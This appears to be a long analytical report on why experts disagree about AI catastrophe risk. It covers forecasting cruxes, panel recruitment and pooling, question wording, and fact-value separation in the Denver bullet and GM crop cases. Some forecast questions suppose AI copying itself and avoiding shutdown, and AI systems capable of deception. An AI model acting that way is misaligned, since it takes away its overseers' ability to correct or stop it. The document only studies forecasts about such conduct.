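In one of the report's examples, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if AI did this by 2030 and fall to 15.7% if it did not. With logarithms to base 10, these shifts are 0.00797 and 0.00266, so the value of the crux is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266, or about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to her. The crux is worth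 about 2% of that, which is similar to the scores of the concerned group's best questions about the years to 2030.

A second score measures how much a crux would reduce the disagreement between two people. The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The table shows the answers of two participants, under the aliases the report gives them:

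| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, present estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues average the two people's odds of a yes, which gives a probability of about 22%. With that weighting, the expected gap after 2030 is about 1 point smaller than today's. On the logarithmic scale, the gap shrinks by 5.35%, which is the basis for the report's finding that the best crux would close about 5% of it.

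If the answer were yes, Yael and Blake would move further apart, because Yael would become more worried and Blake's view would hardly change. They would move closer only if the answer were no, because Yael would then become less worried.

The expected gap shrinks only because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the crux is to resolve yes. A consistent person's current estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. Otherwise, they should already have changed it. If Blake had also put the chance of a yes at 31.5%, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points. People who agree about the next few years therefore cannot expect those years to settle their disagreement about the end of the century, although a surprise might.

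The median skeptic gave this crux a 1% probability, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. But a negative answer would lower the concerned group's median risk estimate only from 25% to about 23%. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that different expectations for the years to 2030 explain little of the dispute, though they may have missed better questions.

These scores depend on people predicting how they would change their minds, which they may do badly. The organisers asked participants twice what they would think if AI killed large numbers of people in two separate, escalating incidents. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median chance of existential catastrophe after such incidents was 37%. In the one-hour version it was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate.

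### Whose change of mind would count

Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates of catastrophe. The table gives the median value of each question as a percentage of a perfect answer:

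| Who changes their mind by 2030 | Value to skeptics | Value to concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters become more worried | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers become less worried | 0% | 2.43% |

If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their own estimates. The question would therefore be expected to widen the disagreement.

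This resembles Kahan and colleagues' experiment with fictitious experts, in which people were more willing to accept an expert who shared their side's view. Group loyalty could produce the same pattern here, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that when people whose reasoning participants trust changed their minds, participants took it as a sign of important new evidence. Someone who now thinks alignment researchers reason badly has little reason to adopt their views in 2030. That is consistent with Bayes' rule, but it means that panel members may discount the people best placed to correct them.

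### Similar totals over a thousand years

The groups were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale, all as a result of AI. The table gives each group's median probability that at least one of them would happen:

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned group |
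|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Whole period | 30% | 40% |

The rows do not add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. The skeptics spread the danger over many centuries, while the concerned group placed nearly all of it in this century. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important intellectual work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median estimate of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among skeptics. Skeptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would develop more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems.

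The groups disagreed about extinction despite their similar totals, which count a future in which AI leaves most people miserable the same as one in which everyone dies. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, compared with 12% for the concerned experts.

### Are these worldviews political?

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining disagreement to worldviews, by which they mean general assumptions about how the world works rather than preferences about hierarchy or equality. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that events seldom follow a theory. Concerned participants gave more weight to the many extinctions caused by the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species. They were also more willing to trust an argument with many steps.

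Both sides agreed that long chains of events are unlikely, but they applied this to opposite outcomes. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is about 3%. The same calculation gives survival a probability of about 3% if survival instead requires five things to go right. The estimate therefore depends on which outcome a person considers the default.

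These differences in priors do not clearly fall along a left-right scale. A conservative might expect slow change out of respect for tradition, or fast change out of admiration for entrepreneurs. The report gives no measure of participants' politics or cultural worldviews, so whether the priors were ideological is unknown. Even with such a measure, a sample of 22 people would have been too small to detect any but a very large political difference.

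Politics could more easily have influenced the debate through participants' expectations about institutions. Several concerned participants thought that competition would make AI companies reckless, while several skeptics thought that people would notice the danger and respond. Distrust of corporations was part of the egalitarian index that predicted caution among radiation scientists. But faith in regulation is hardly a conservative trait, so the skeptics do not fit neatly on the opposite side of that index. The concerned participants who became less worried when governments began to respond were also treating institutional behavior as a question that evidence could settle.

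The organisers asked one question about party politics, which was whether, by 2030, the share of Americans who consider AI a top priority would be at least twice as high in one major party as in the other. The median probability was 20% in both groups, and the answer would not have changed the median participant's estimated probability of catastrophe in either group.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives may all have contributed to the differences. Social networks are another plausible source, since many of the concerned participants came from one intellectual community and most of the skeptics had become known through forecasting tournaments. People in either group could acquire similar priors from their colleagues without sharing a political outlook.

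### Causal beliefs and values in podcast debates

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), a much larger analysis of public arguments, also found that moral disagreement was not the main source of disputes over existential risk. It uses interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American programme with many guests from science and technology. The September 2026 version covers episodes released from April 2018 to March 2026.

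They used several large language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including ones the guest had left unstated. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the points where the two could not both be right. A root disagreement is one that would remain even if the pair settled all their others. The table compares the share of each type of premise in the arguments with its share of root disagreements:

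| Type of premise | Existential risk: premises | Existential risk: disagreements | Jobs: premises | Jobs: disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

The remaining disagreements are about definitions. On existential risk, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Values were more prominent in debates about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a genuine relationship, but the sample included few of these debates.

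Explanations based on cultural worldviews may well predict this pattern, although Koçak and colleagues say they would not. Cultural cognition theory would predict that egalitarians and individualists argue about whether a technology is dangerous even when neither mentions equality or freedom. A transcript of two people disagreeing about causes cannot show why each of them finds a particular causal story convincing. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they study the arguments people express and make no claims about why people make them.

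They also cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support. But its organisers asked participants for probabilities, not for judgments about how much risk would be acceptable, so moral disagreements had little chance to appear. Together, the two studies show that people disagree about AI catastrophe mainly over what will happen, but not whether political values helped form those expectations.

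### Which group's near-term forecasts were better?

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters had nearly identical accuracy overall. On AI, however, both groups had expected too little progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what actually happened:

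| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should therefore now put more weight on the specialists' view of AI progress. However, the four results are not independent evidence, because they all reflect the same general improvement in AI.

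Specialists did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Specialists also made the larger overestimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. In both AI and climate technology, specialists expected faster change than superforecasters did, so a general belief that the world changes slowly made forecasts less accurate for AI and more accurate for climate technology.

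The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, including risk from AI. The results apply only to the tournament's participants, and the organisers recruited the concerned group in the 2023 debate separately. Many more of the tournament's questions and nearly all the cruxes from the debate will have answers by the end of 2030.

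## Who sits on AI risk panels and how the questions are worded

The organisers of the eight-week debate recruited equal numbers of skeptics and concerned participants to study their disagreement. Most panels instead aim to tell governments and the public what experts think. When experts' estimates differ more than a hundredfold, a panel's result depends heavily on whom the organisers recruit, how they combine the estimates and what exactly they ask.

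Three current panels gather expert views differently. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answer separately. Participants in a Delphi study run from MIT and the University of Queensland also answer separately, but receive anonymous feedback between rounds. The International AI Safety Report 2026 is closer to the work of a sitting committee, because a team writes a single text with advice from government nominees.

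### How recruitment can set the answer

After the eight-week debate, the median skeptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. Suppose everyone on a panel gives one of these two answers. The organisers then pool the answers, which means combining them into one figure:

| Share of the panel that is concerned | Average probability | Average in log-odds | Median |
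|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 5.1% | 0.45% | 0.12% |
| One half | 10.1% | 1.7% | Midway between the groups |
| Three quarters | 15.0% | 6.2% | 20% |

To average in log-odds, the organisers convert each probability to odds, average the logarithms of the odds and convert the result back to a probability. The skeptics' odds are 1 to 832 and the concerned group's are 1 to 4. With equal numbers of each, the pooled odds are 1 to the square root of 832 × 4, or about 1 to 58, which is a probability of 1.7%.

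As the concerned share rises from a quarter to three quarters, the ordinary average triples and the log-odds average increases almost fourteenfold, even though each person's estimate stays the same. The ordinary average depends mostly on the high estimates, while very low estimates can sharply reduce the log-odds average. If every skeptic on the first panel gave 0.0001%, the lowest estimate any skeptic gave after the debate, the ordinary average would barely move from 5%, but the log-odds average would fall from 0.45% to 0.002%. A convenor who wants a high or low figure can therefore get one by choosing the members, the method, or both.

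A survey of AI safety leaders in February 2026 drew criticism over whom it sampled. The 59 respondents were attending a summit on existential risk, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, had given them memos promoting certain priorities, and had then presented their answers as agreement among the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. A second critic pointed out that people who expect advanced AI to be far off are less likely to become AI safety leaders, and that those who work on AI's present harms are unlikely to attend such a summit.

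One of the organisers agreed that the invitations favoured a particular outlook, as one would expect at an event about existential risk, but thought the critic had overstated the memos' influence. Many attendees had probably considered the questions beforehand or answered before reading much. Even if the memos had no effect, the 25% figure reflects the views of people at the summit and is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

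### Who chose the members

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 as a monthly survey that will run for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They compiled lists of highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, employees of AI companies and staff at policy institutes, and let invitees recommend others. By the third survey, 339 experts had taken part, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

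*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. Panel members needed two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The team invited people from its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and published a form that anyone could use to nominate themselves. Of the 826 people invited directly or nominated by a colleague, 163 completed the survey, so up to 109 members came through the networks or the public form.

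Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. To use invented numbers, suppose half of a panel's members put the chance of some disaster at 40% and the other half at 3%, for an average of 21.5%. If the worried experts were twice as likely to join as the others, they would make up only a third of the wider field, and the field's average would be about 15%.

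The study's funder, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, reviewed the design but did not influence the analysis. Two of the bank's employees joined the panel, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, but two people out of 272 could hardly change the averages. Many other participants became co-authors of the paper, which gives them a stake in its reception. However, they answered anonymously, and the core team designed and analysed the study.

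Governments had a direct role only in the third panel, the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its expert advisers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list China, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the European Union among the nominators, but not the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies. Many of the report's writers and senior advisers do work at American institutions.

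Governments nominate advisers who give technical feedback, but Bengio and a team of more than 30 writers have full discretion over the text, so a government cannot control the wording by nominating a skeptic or an alarmist. The people who choose the writers therefore have more influence over the conclusions than the governments do.

### What the organisers recorded

None of the three panels has published its experts' political ideology or cultural worldview:

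| | LEAP | Delphi study | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the experts | A research institute, with some referrals | University researchers, with referrals and volunteers | Governments and international bodies for the advisory panel |
| Published background of experts | Profession, experience, age, gender, continent, education, work at a top AI company, ties to effective altruism | Region, type of organisation, gender, fields of expertise | Names and institutions |
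| What experts produce | Separate forecasts | Separate ratings, open to revision | Comments on a jointly written text |

Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers of LEAP's public sample to match the party balance of the US population and made a special effort to recruit Republicans over 50. They made no such adjustment for the experts, who come from many countries and for whom there is no equivalent census of political views.

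The closest measure of outlook among LEAP's experts is affiliation with effective altruism. Of the people invited, 14% had ties to the movement, compared with 28% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues describe this as a difference in ideology, but their definition also covers anyone whose employer has received funding linked to the movement and anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or catastrophic risk. It therefore mixes beliefs with employment and research field, and it does not measure whether a person is on the political left or right.

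Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight to correct the imbalance, and the overall results hardly changed. This is only partly reassuring, because LEAP mostly reports medians, and a median can stay the same when an average changes. If everyone with ties to effective altruism had answered 20% and everyone else 0.12%, cutting the first group's weight from 28% to 14% would reduce the average from 5.7% to 2.9% but leave the median at 0.12%. The test also covered only LEAP's first three surveys, which dealt with AI's progress, its use in science and its adoption. Effective altruism has long been concerned with existential risk, so its members may differ from other experts more on catastrophe than on questions such as how many taxis will be self-driving.

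### Small differences between professions

LEAP's computer scientists, economists, company employees and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of groups on every question with a clear link to faster or slower AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant. They consider this close to chance, though at the usual 5% threshold chance would produce about 20. The excess is hard to interpret because the same people answered many related questions.

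Individual experts still disagreed a great deal. On questions where they could express uncertainty, about half the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Unlike in the GM crop dispute, profession does not appear to explain the disagreement. But the LEAP comparisons concern how quickly AI will advance and spread, and economists and computer scientists could agree on that while disagreeing about AI's dangers.

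Superforecasters differed from the experts somewhat more, expecting less progress in 26% of forecasts, more in 4%, and about the same in the rest. Adding superforecasters to a panel would therefore change its forecasts more than replacing economists with computer scientists.

In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. While 163 people considered themselves knowledgeable about AI's lack of transparency, only 34 did about its environmental harm. The study's ranking of 24 risks therefore compares the judgments of 24 overlapping groups. Its main results do not compare the answers of different kinds of experts, such as company researchers and academics.

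Each group may have its own slant, since people who already fear a harm are more likely to study it. If politics influences which harms researchers choose to study, the experts who rated inequality may have different politics from those who rated cyberattacks. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, the order differed from that of the severity ratings. Excessive reliance on AI, for example, ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth in severity. The different question may explain part of that change, since a person can be concerned about a harm that is common but seldom severe.

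The International AI Safety Report contains no individual estimates to compare, because its advisers comment on a shared draft. The senior advisers include people with very different views. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell have warned that AI could cause human extinction, while Arvind Narayanan has argued for treating it as a normal technology. A joint text can describe such a dispute, but readers cannot tell from it how many advisers favoured each side.

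Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the report's scope to risks from the most capable AI systems. The 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the new edition leaves largely to other bodies, including a United Nations panel. This makes the assessment more focused but leaves out several harms prominent in left-wing criticism of technology companies. A choice of scope can therefore alter a report's political slant even when the panel's members and their estimates stay the same.

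### What counts as a catastrophe

In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if governments and companies took no additional measures. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. The study's definition of "catastrophic" is much broader than mass death.

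For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The catastrophic level included more than a million deaths, financial losses of more than $100 billion, a "total surveillance state", and the global collapse of democracy. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, the organisers told experts to use the highest level that applied when an event could cause several types of harm. A wave of fraud that cost $150 billion and caused no deaths would therefore count as catastrophic. The researchers had set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot testing because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

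Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equally bad. Some of the descriptions also call for political judgment. Two experts could expect exactly the same events and disagree about whether they count as "systemic oppression at global scale". Their politics would then affect the percentages they gave, even if it didn't affect which events they expected.

LEAP's members answered questions about major harms in May and June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the estimates vary enormously with the size of the harm:

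| Outcome | Period | Panel | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | LEAP | 62% (median) |
| Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, with no additional measures | By 2030 | Delphi | 21.5% (average) |
| AI-related deaths of over 10% of humanity, if progress is rapid | By 2030 | LEAP | 1% (median) |
| AI-related deaths of over 10% of humanity, if progress is slow | By 2030 | LEAP | 0.08% (median) |

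The Delphi figure is more than twenty times LEAP's 1%, but the two figures are not directly comparable as measures of concern. LEAP asked about the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people. That is hundreds of times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths, and the Delphi question also counted financial losses. The Delphi study reports averages, which a minority of very high estimates can raise, while LEAP reports medians. Differences in recruitment may explain some of the remaining gap, but measuring how much would require asking both panels the same question.

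### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

LEAP's members gave separate estimates of catastrophic risk for two possible futures. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both intellectual and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

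| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are conditional probabilities, estimates that assume something else has happened. They separate beliefs about how fast AI will advance from beliefs about how dangerous it will be at a given speed, which a single estimate would combine. Suppose two experts both accept the table's figures for 2100 and, for simplicity, that progress can only be slow or rapid. An expert who gives rapid progress a 10% chance should put the overall risk at 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.8%. One who gives it an 80% chance should put the overall risk at 8.4%. A panel that asked only for the overall risk would record a threefold disagreement about danger, although the two experts disagree only about speed.

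The distinction also helps when looking for ideological priors, because it separates forecasts of technical progress from expectations about institutions, where political values seem more likely to matter. For example, LEAP's members disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protective rules before a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity.

Conditional forecasts do not show what would happen if a government deliberately slowed AI down. Experts may imagine that rapid progress comes with an arms race between countries, or that slow progress follows a financial crash. Those circumstances carry their own risks, so speed alone may not explain the fivefold difference by 2100.

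The Delphi study's estimates were conditional too. Besides the scenario with no additional measures, experts considered one in which governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 21.5% in the first scenario and about 12% in the second. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid anchoring experts on a particular figure, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. An expert who trusts regulators might have pictured effective inspections, while one who distrusts them might have pictured useless paperwork. The estimates for the second scenario may therefore reflect expectations about government that the study did not record.

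### A question about other people's answers

In its first report on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute stated that the average expert gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. But the 23% was a predicted share of votes, not the probability of rapid progress. As *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out, the survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of what had happened.

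The blogger titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* why the two figures can differ. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. Because the institute scores answers by the square of their error, 26% is also the answer that should earn the best score. But someone who considers rapid progress impossible, and expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" out of enthusiasm, would give almost the same answer.

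Some respondents probably missed the distinction as well. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly taken up by the three scenarios, and at least one superforecaster has admitted to misreading it. Some answers may therefore be probabilities and others predicted shares, and correcting the report can't separate them.

After discussions with titotal, the institute corrected the wording. It defended the question by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has advanced, but anyone can score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes. It also argued that the mistake did not affect the report's main findings. titotal accepts that these points are reasonable and that the problem concerns one question out of 18, but would have asked experts directly for their own probability and added a second question for scoring.

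Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected to the scenarios. Even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Experts who expected less progress still had to choose "slow", and reading such an ambitious minimum may have raised their expectations. The same problem could affect the catastrophe forecasts, since experts who expected AI to stall had no scenario that matched their view.

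By spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute was asking LEAP's members for the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This wording removes the confusion between a probability and a share of votes, but the outcome still depends on who is on the panel when it votes. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds. If skeptics were more likely to leave than enthusiasts, the panel could recognise artificial general intelligence sooner even if the technology were the same.

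### What balance would mean for AI

None of these panels has to meet the membership standard in the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires committees that advise US federal agencies to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work they do. The Act does not list the points of view that count, so officials have to decide which disagreements matter for each committee.

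Balancing an AI panel by political party, the most obvious interpretation of balance, might change its estimates very little. Bao's results predict that moderately liberal and moderately conservative AI scientists differ by 0.38 points when rating AI's social risks on a seven-point scale. Replacing half of a moderately liberal panel with moderate conservatives would therefore lower its average rating by about 0.19 points. The effect on estimates of catastrophe could be larger or smaller. Equal numbers of liberals and conservatives would also overrepresent conservatives, because the field leans liberal.

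Balance between skeptics and concerned experts would affect the estimates far more. A committee that deliberates has good reason to seek this balance, because it would help ensure that each side's arguments are scrutinised. But it would make a pooled estimate almost meaningless. The average in the eight-week debate is 10.1% only because the organisers chose equal numbers from the two groups. A panel recruited this way should publish each group's estimates separately. To describe the whole field, organisers need something closer to LEAP's approach, defining the population first and then checking how the respondents differ from it.

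The International AI Safety Report has a balance of advisers from different countries. This may make its findings more acceptable to governments, but nominees from Kenya and Japan could hold identical views about AI. National balance also does little to represent political differences within a country, since the government in office nominates the adviser.

Organisers who want to know whether political balance matters could start by asking members about their ideology in confidence. Many AI scientists were willing to answer such questions in Bao's survey. A panel of LEAP's size (339 experts) would have a good chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.15 or more between ideology and estimated risk. But the association Bao found for social conservatism was 0.11, which a panel of that size might miss, so a null result would not rule out an effect that small.

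## Separating factual estimates from value judgments

Asking panel members about their politics can show whether their estimates vary with ideology, but it doesn't keep their values out of the panel's conclusion. Some organisers have tried to keep them out by asking experts only about facts and getting the value judgments from officials. Others ask each participant for factual estimates and value judgments, and record the two separately. The main evidence on these designs comes from one city's decision about police ammunition and from interviews with individual specialists on GM crops. Philosophers dispute whether experts can separate facts from values at all.

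### The Denver bullet dispute

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed handgun bullets with hollow-point ones, which flatten on impact. They argued that a person hit by a round-nosed bullet could too often shoot back, and that hollow-point bullets would penetrate less deeply and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that the new bullets caused far worse injuries. The proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) would have banned them. Both sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

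The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman then stepped in, and published their account in *Science* in 1976. Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, explains that they saw a confusion of roles. By arguing for one bullet or another, policymakers had become poor ballistics experts, and ballistics experts had become poor policymakers. Hammond and Adelman divided the work into steps:

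1. Policymakers said which effects of a bullet mattered. They named three: the chance of stopping someone from returning fire, the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders.
2. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each effect.
3. Policymakers considered how much weight each effect deserved. They could not agree, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights.
4. Hammond and Adelman combined the weights with the ratings to find the best bullet.

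An invented example shows how the calculation works. The ratings run from 0 to 100, and higher is always better. Each of the last three columns gives the bullets' totals under a different set of weights, which are listed in the same order as the effects.

| Bullet | Stopping power | Avoiding serious injury | Protecting bystanders | Equal weights | 80%, 10%, 10% | 20%, 40%, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
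| Standard | 30 | 60 | 55 | 48.3 | 35.5 | 52.0 |
| Hollow-point | 80 | 30 | 35 | 48.3 | 70.5 | 42.0 |
| Alternative | 65 | 70 | 70 | 68.3 | 66.0 | 69.0 |

The alternative beats the standard bullet on every effect, so no set of weights could justify keeping the standard one. The choice between the alternative and the hollow-point depends on values. If the two kinds of harm share the remaining weight equally, the hollow-point scores higher only if stopping power gets more than about 71% of the total weight. Anyone who prefers the hollow-point therefore has to defend giving stopping power that much weight, which ballistics alone cannot justify.

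The real ratings showed that a more effective bullet did not have to be a more dangerous one, which the argument over particular bullets had obscured. Injury depended mostly on how deeply a bullet penetrated, while stopping power depended on the width of the entry wound. Hammond and Adelman found a bullet with more stopping power than the standard one and less risk of injury to the person shot or to bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the police had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

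Weighting the effects equally involved a value judgment, even though equal weights seem neutral. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so counting both gave two-thirds of the total weight to what was nearly a single quality. Treating them as one effect would have given it half.

### When disagreement about weights matters

According to Dawes, only eight bullets were worth considering, because every other bullet had a rival that was better on stopping power or harm and at least as good on the remaining measure. Any sensible weighting of the two measures would have led to one of the eight. The experts' ratings therefore ruled out most of the bad choices before anyone had to settle a question of values.

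Dawes also argues that the exact weights often make little difference. Suppose two people give many options the same ratings on two qualities, but one person gives double weight to the first quality and the other to the second. If the qualities are unrelated and vary equally, their totals have a correlation of 0.80, so the two people will rank most options similarly.

This reassurance depends on the qualities not pulling against each other. If the correlation between them is *r*, the correlation between the two people's totals is:

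(4 + 5*r*) ÷ (5 + 4*r*)

When *r* is −0.8, the result is zero, and one person's ranking can't be used to predict the other's. Many disputes about risk are closer to this case. A stricter radiation standard, for example, may prevent more cancers but costs more. Once an organiser has discarded every option that is worse than another in all respects, choosing among the rest requires trade-offs. Denver was fortunate to have a bullet that was better than the existing one in every respect.

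The case shows that opponents in a bitter public dispute can accept a decision made this way. It is weaker evidence that the procedure reduces expert bias, because no comparison group of experts answered the original, mixed question. Hammond nevertheless continued to recommend the general approach. In *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992) argue that policymakers often fail to apply scientific information because they overlook existing methods for handling uncertainty in scientific judgments. The subtitle, *Separating Truth from Justice*, refers to the division of labour they have in mind.

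### Multicriteria mapping of GM crops

Denver's procedure required everyone to accept the same three criteria. Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, and Sue Mayer, the director of the campaign group GeneWatch UK, developed a method for disputes in which people don't agree on the criteria. In multicriteria mapping, each participant chooses their own criteria, and the researchers compare the resulting assessments without merging them into one.

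*A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 2001) applied the method to GM oilseed rape in Britain. The food company Unilever funded the study, which took place in 1998 and 1999, at the height of the national controversy. The twelve participants came from government, universities, industry and public interest groups. Each gave a separate interview, so the group was not a sitting panel.

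All the participants considered six strategies: organic farming, integrated pest management, conventional intensive farming, and GM crops under three different policies. Between them, they added 18 more of their own. Each participant chose criteria, scored every strategy on them under both optimistic and pessimistic assumptions, and then weighted the criteria. A computer program combined the scores and weights into a range for each strategy, and participants could revise their answers after seeing how changes in the weights affected the ranking.

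Suppose a participant uses two criteria, giving wildlife 60% of the weight and crop yield 40%:

| Strategy | Wildlife score | Yield score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 70 to 90 | 30 to 50 | 54 to 74 |
| GM | 20 to 70 | 60 to 90 | 36 to 78 |

The ranges overlap, so the first participant thinks GM crops could turn out better or much worse than organic ones. A second participant accepts all these scores and agrees that wildlife matters one and a half times as much as yield, but adds a third criterion, farmers' independence from seed companies, and gives it 30% of the weight. If organic farming scores 80 to 90 on independence and GM crops score 10 to 30, the totals become 62 to 79 for organic and 28 to 64 for GM. The ranges now barely overlap, although the two participants agree about everything they both considered.

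Stirling and Mayer found that participants differed mainly over which issues to include, how to define them and how to measure performance. The participants used 117 criteria in all. Participants also differed in their views of the technical uncertainties and in how they weighted the criteria, but the weights explained only part of the disagreement. No participant, even from government or industry, thought official risk assessments covered all the criteria that mattered.

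The map also showed some common ground. One industry participant rated organic farming as highly as any GM strategy. One opponent of GM crops conceded that some GM strategies at their best might match some alternatives at their worst. A panel that asked both people for a verdict would probably have missed this overlap.

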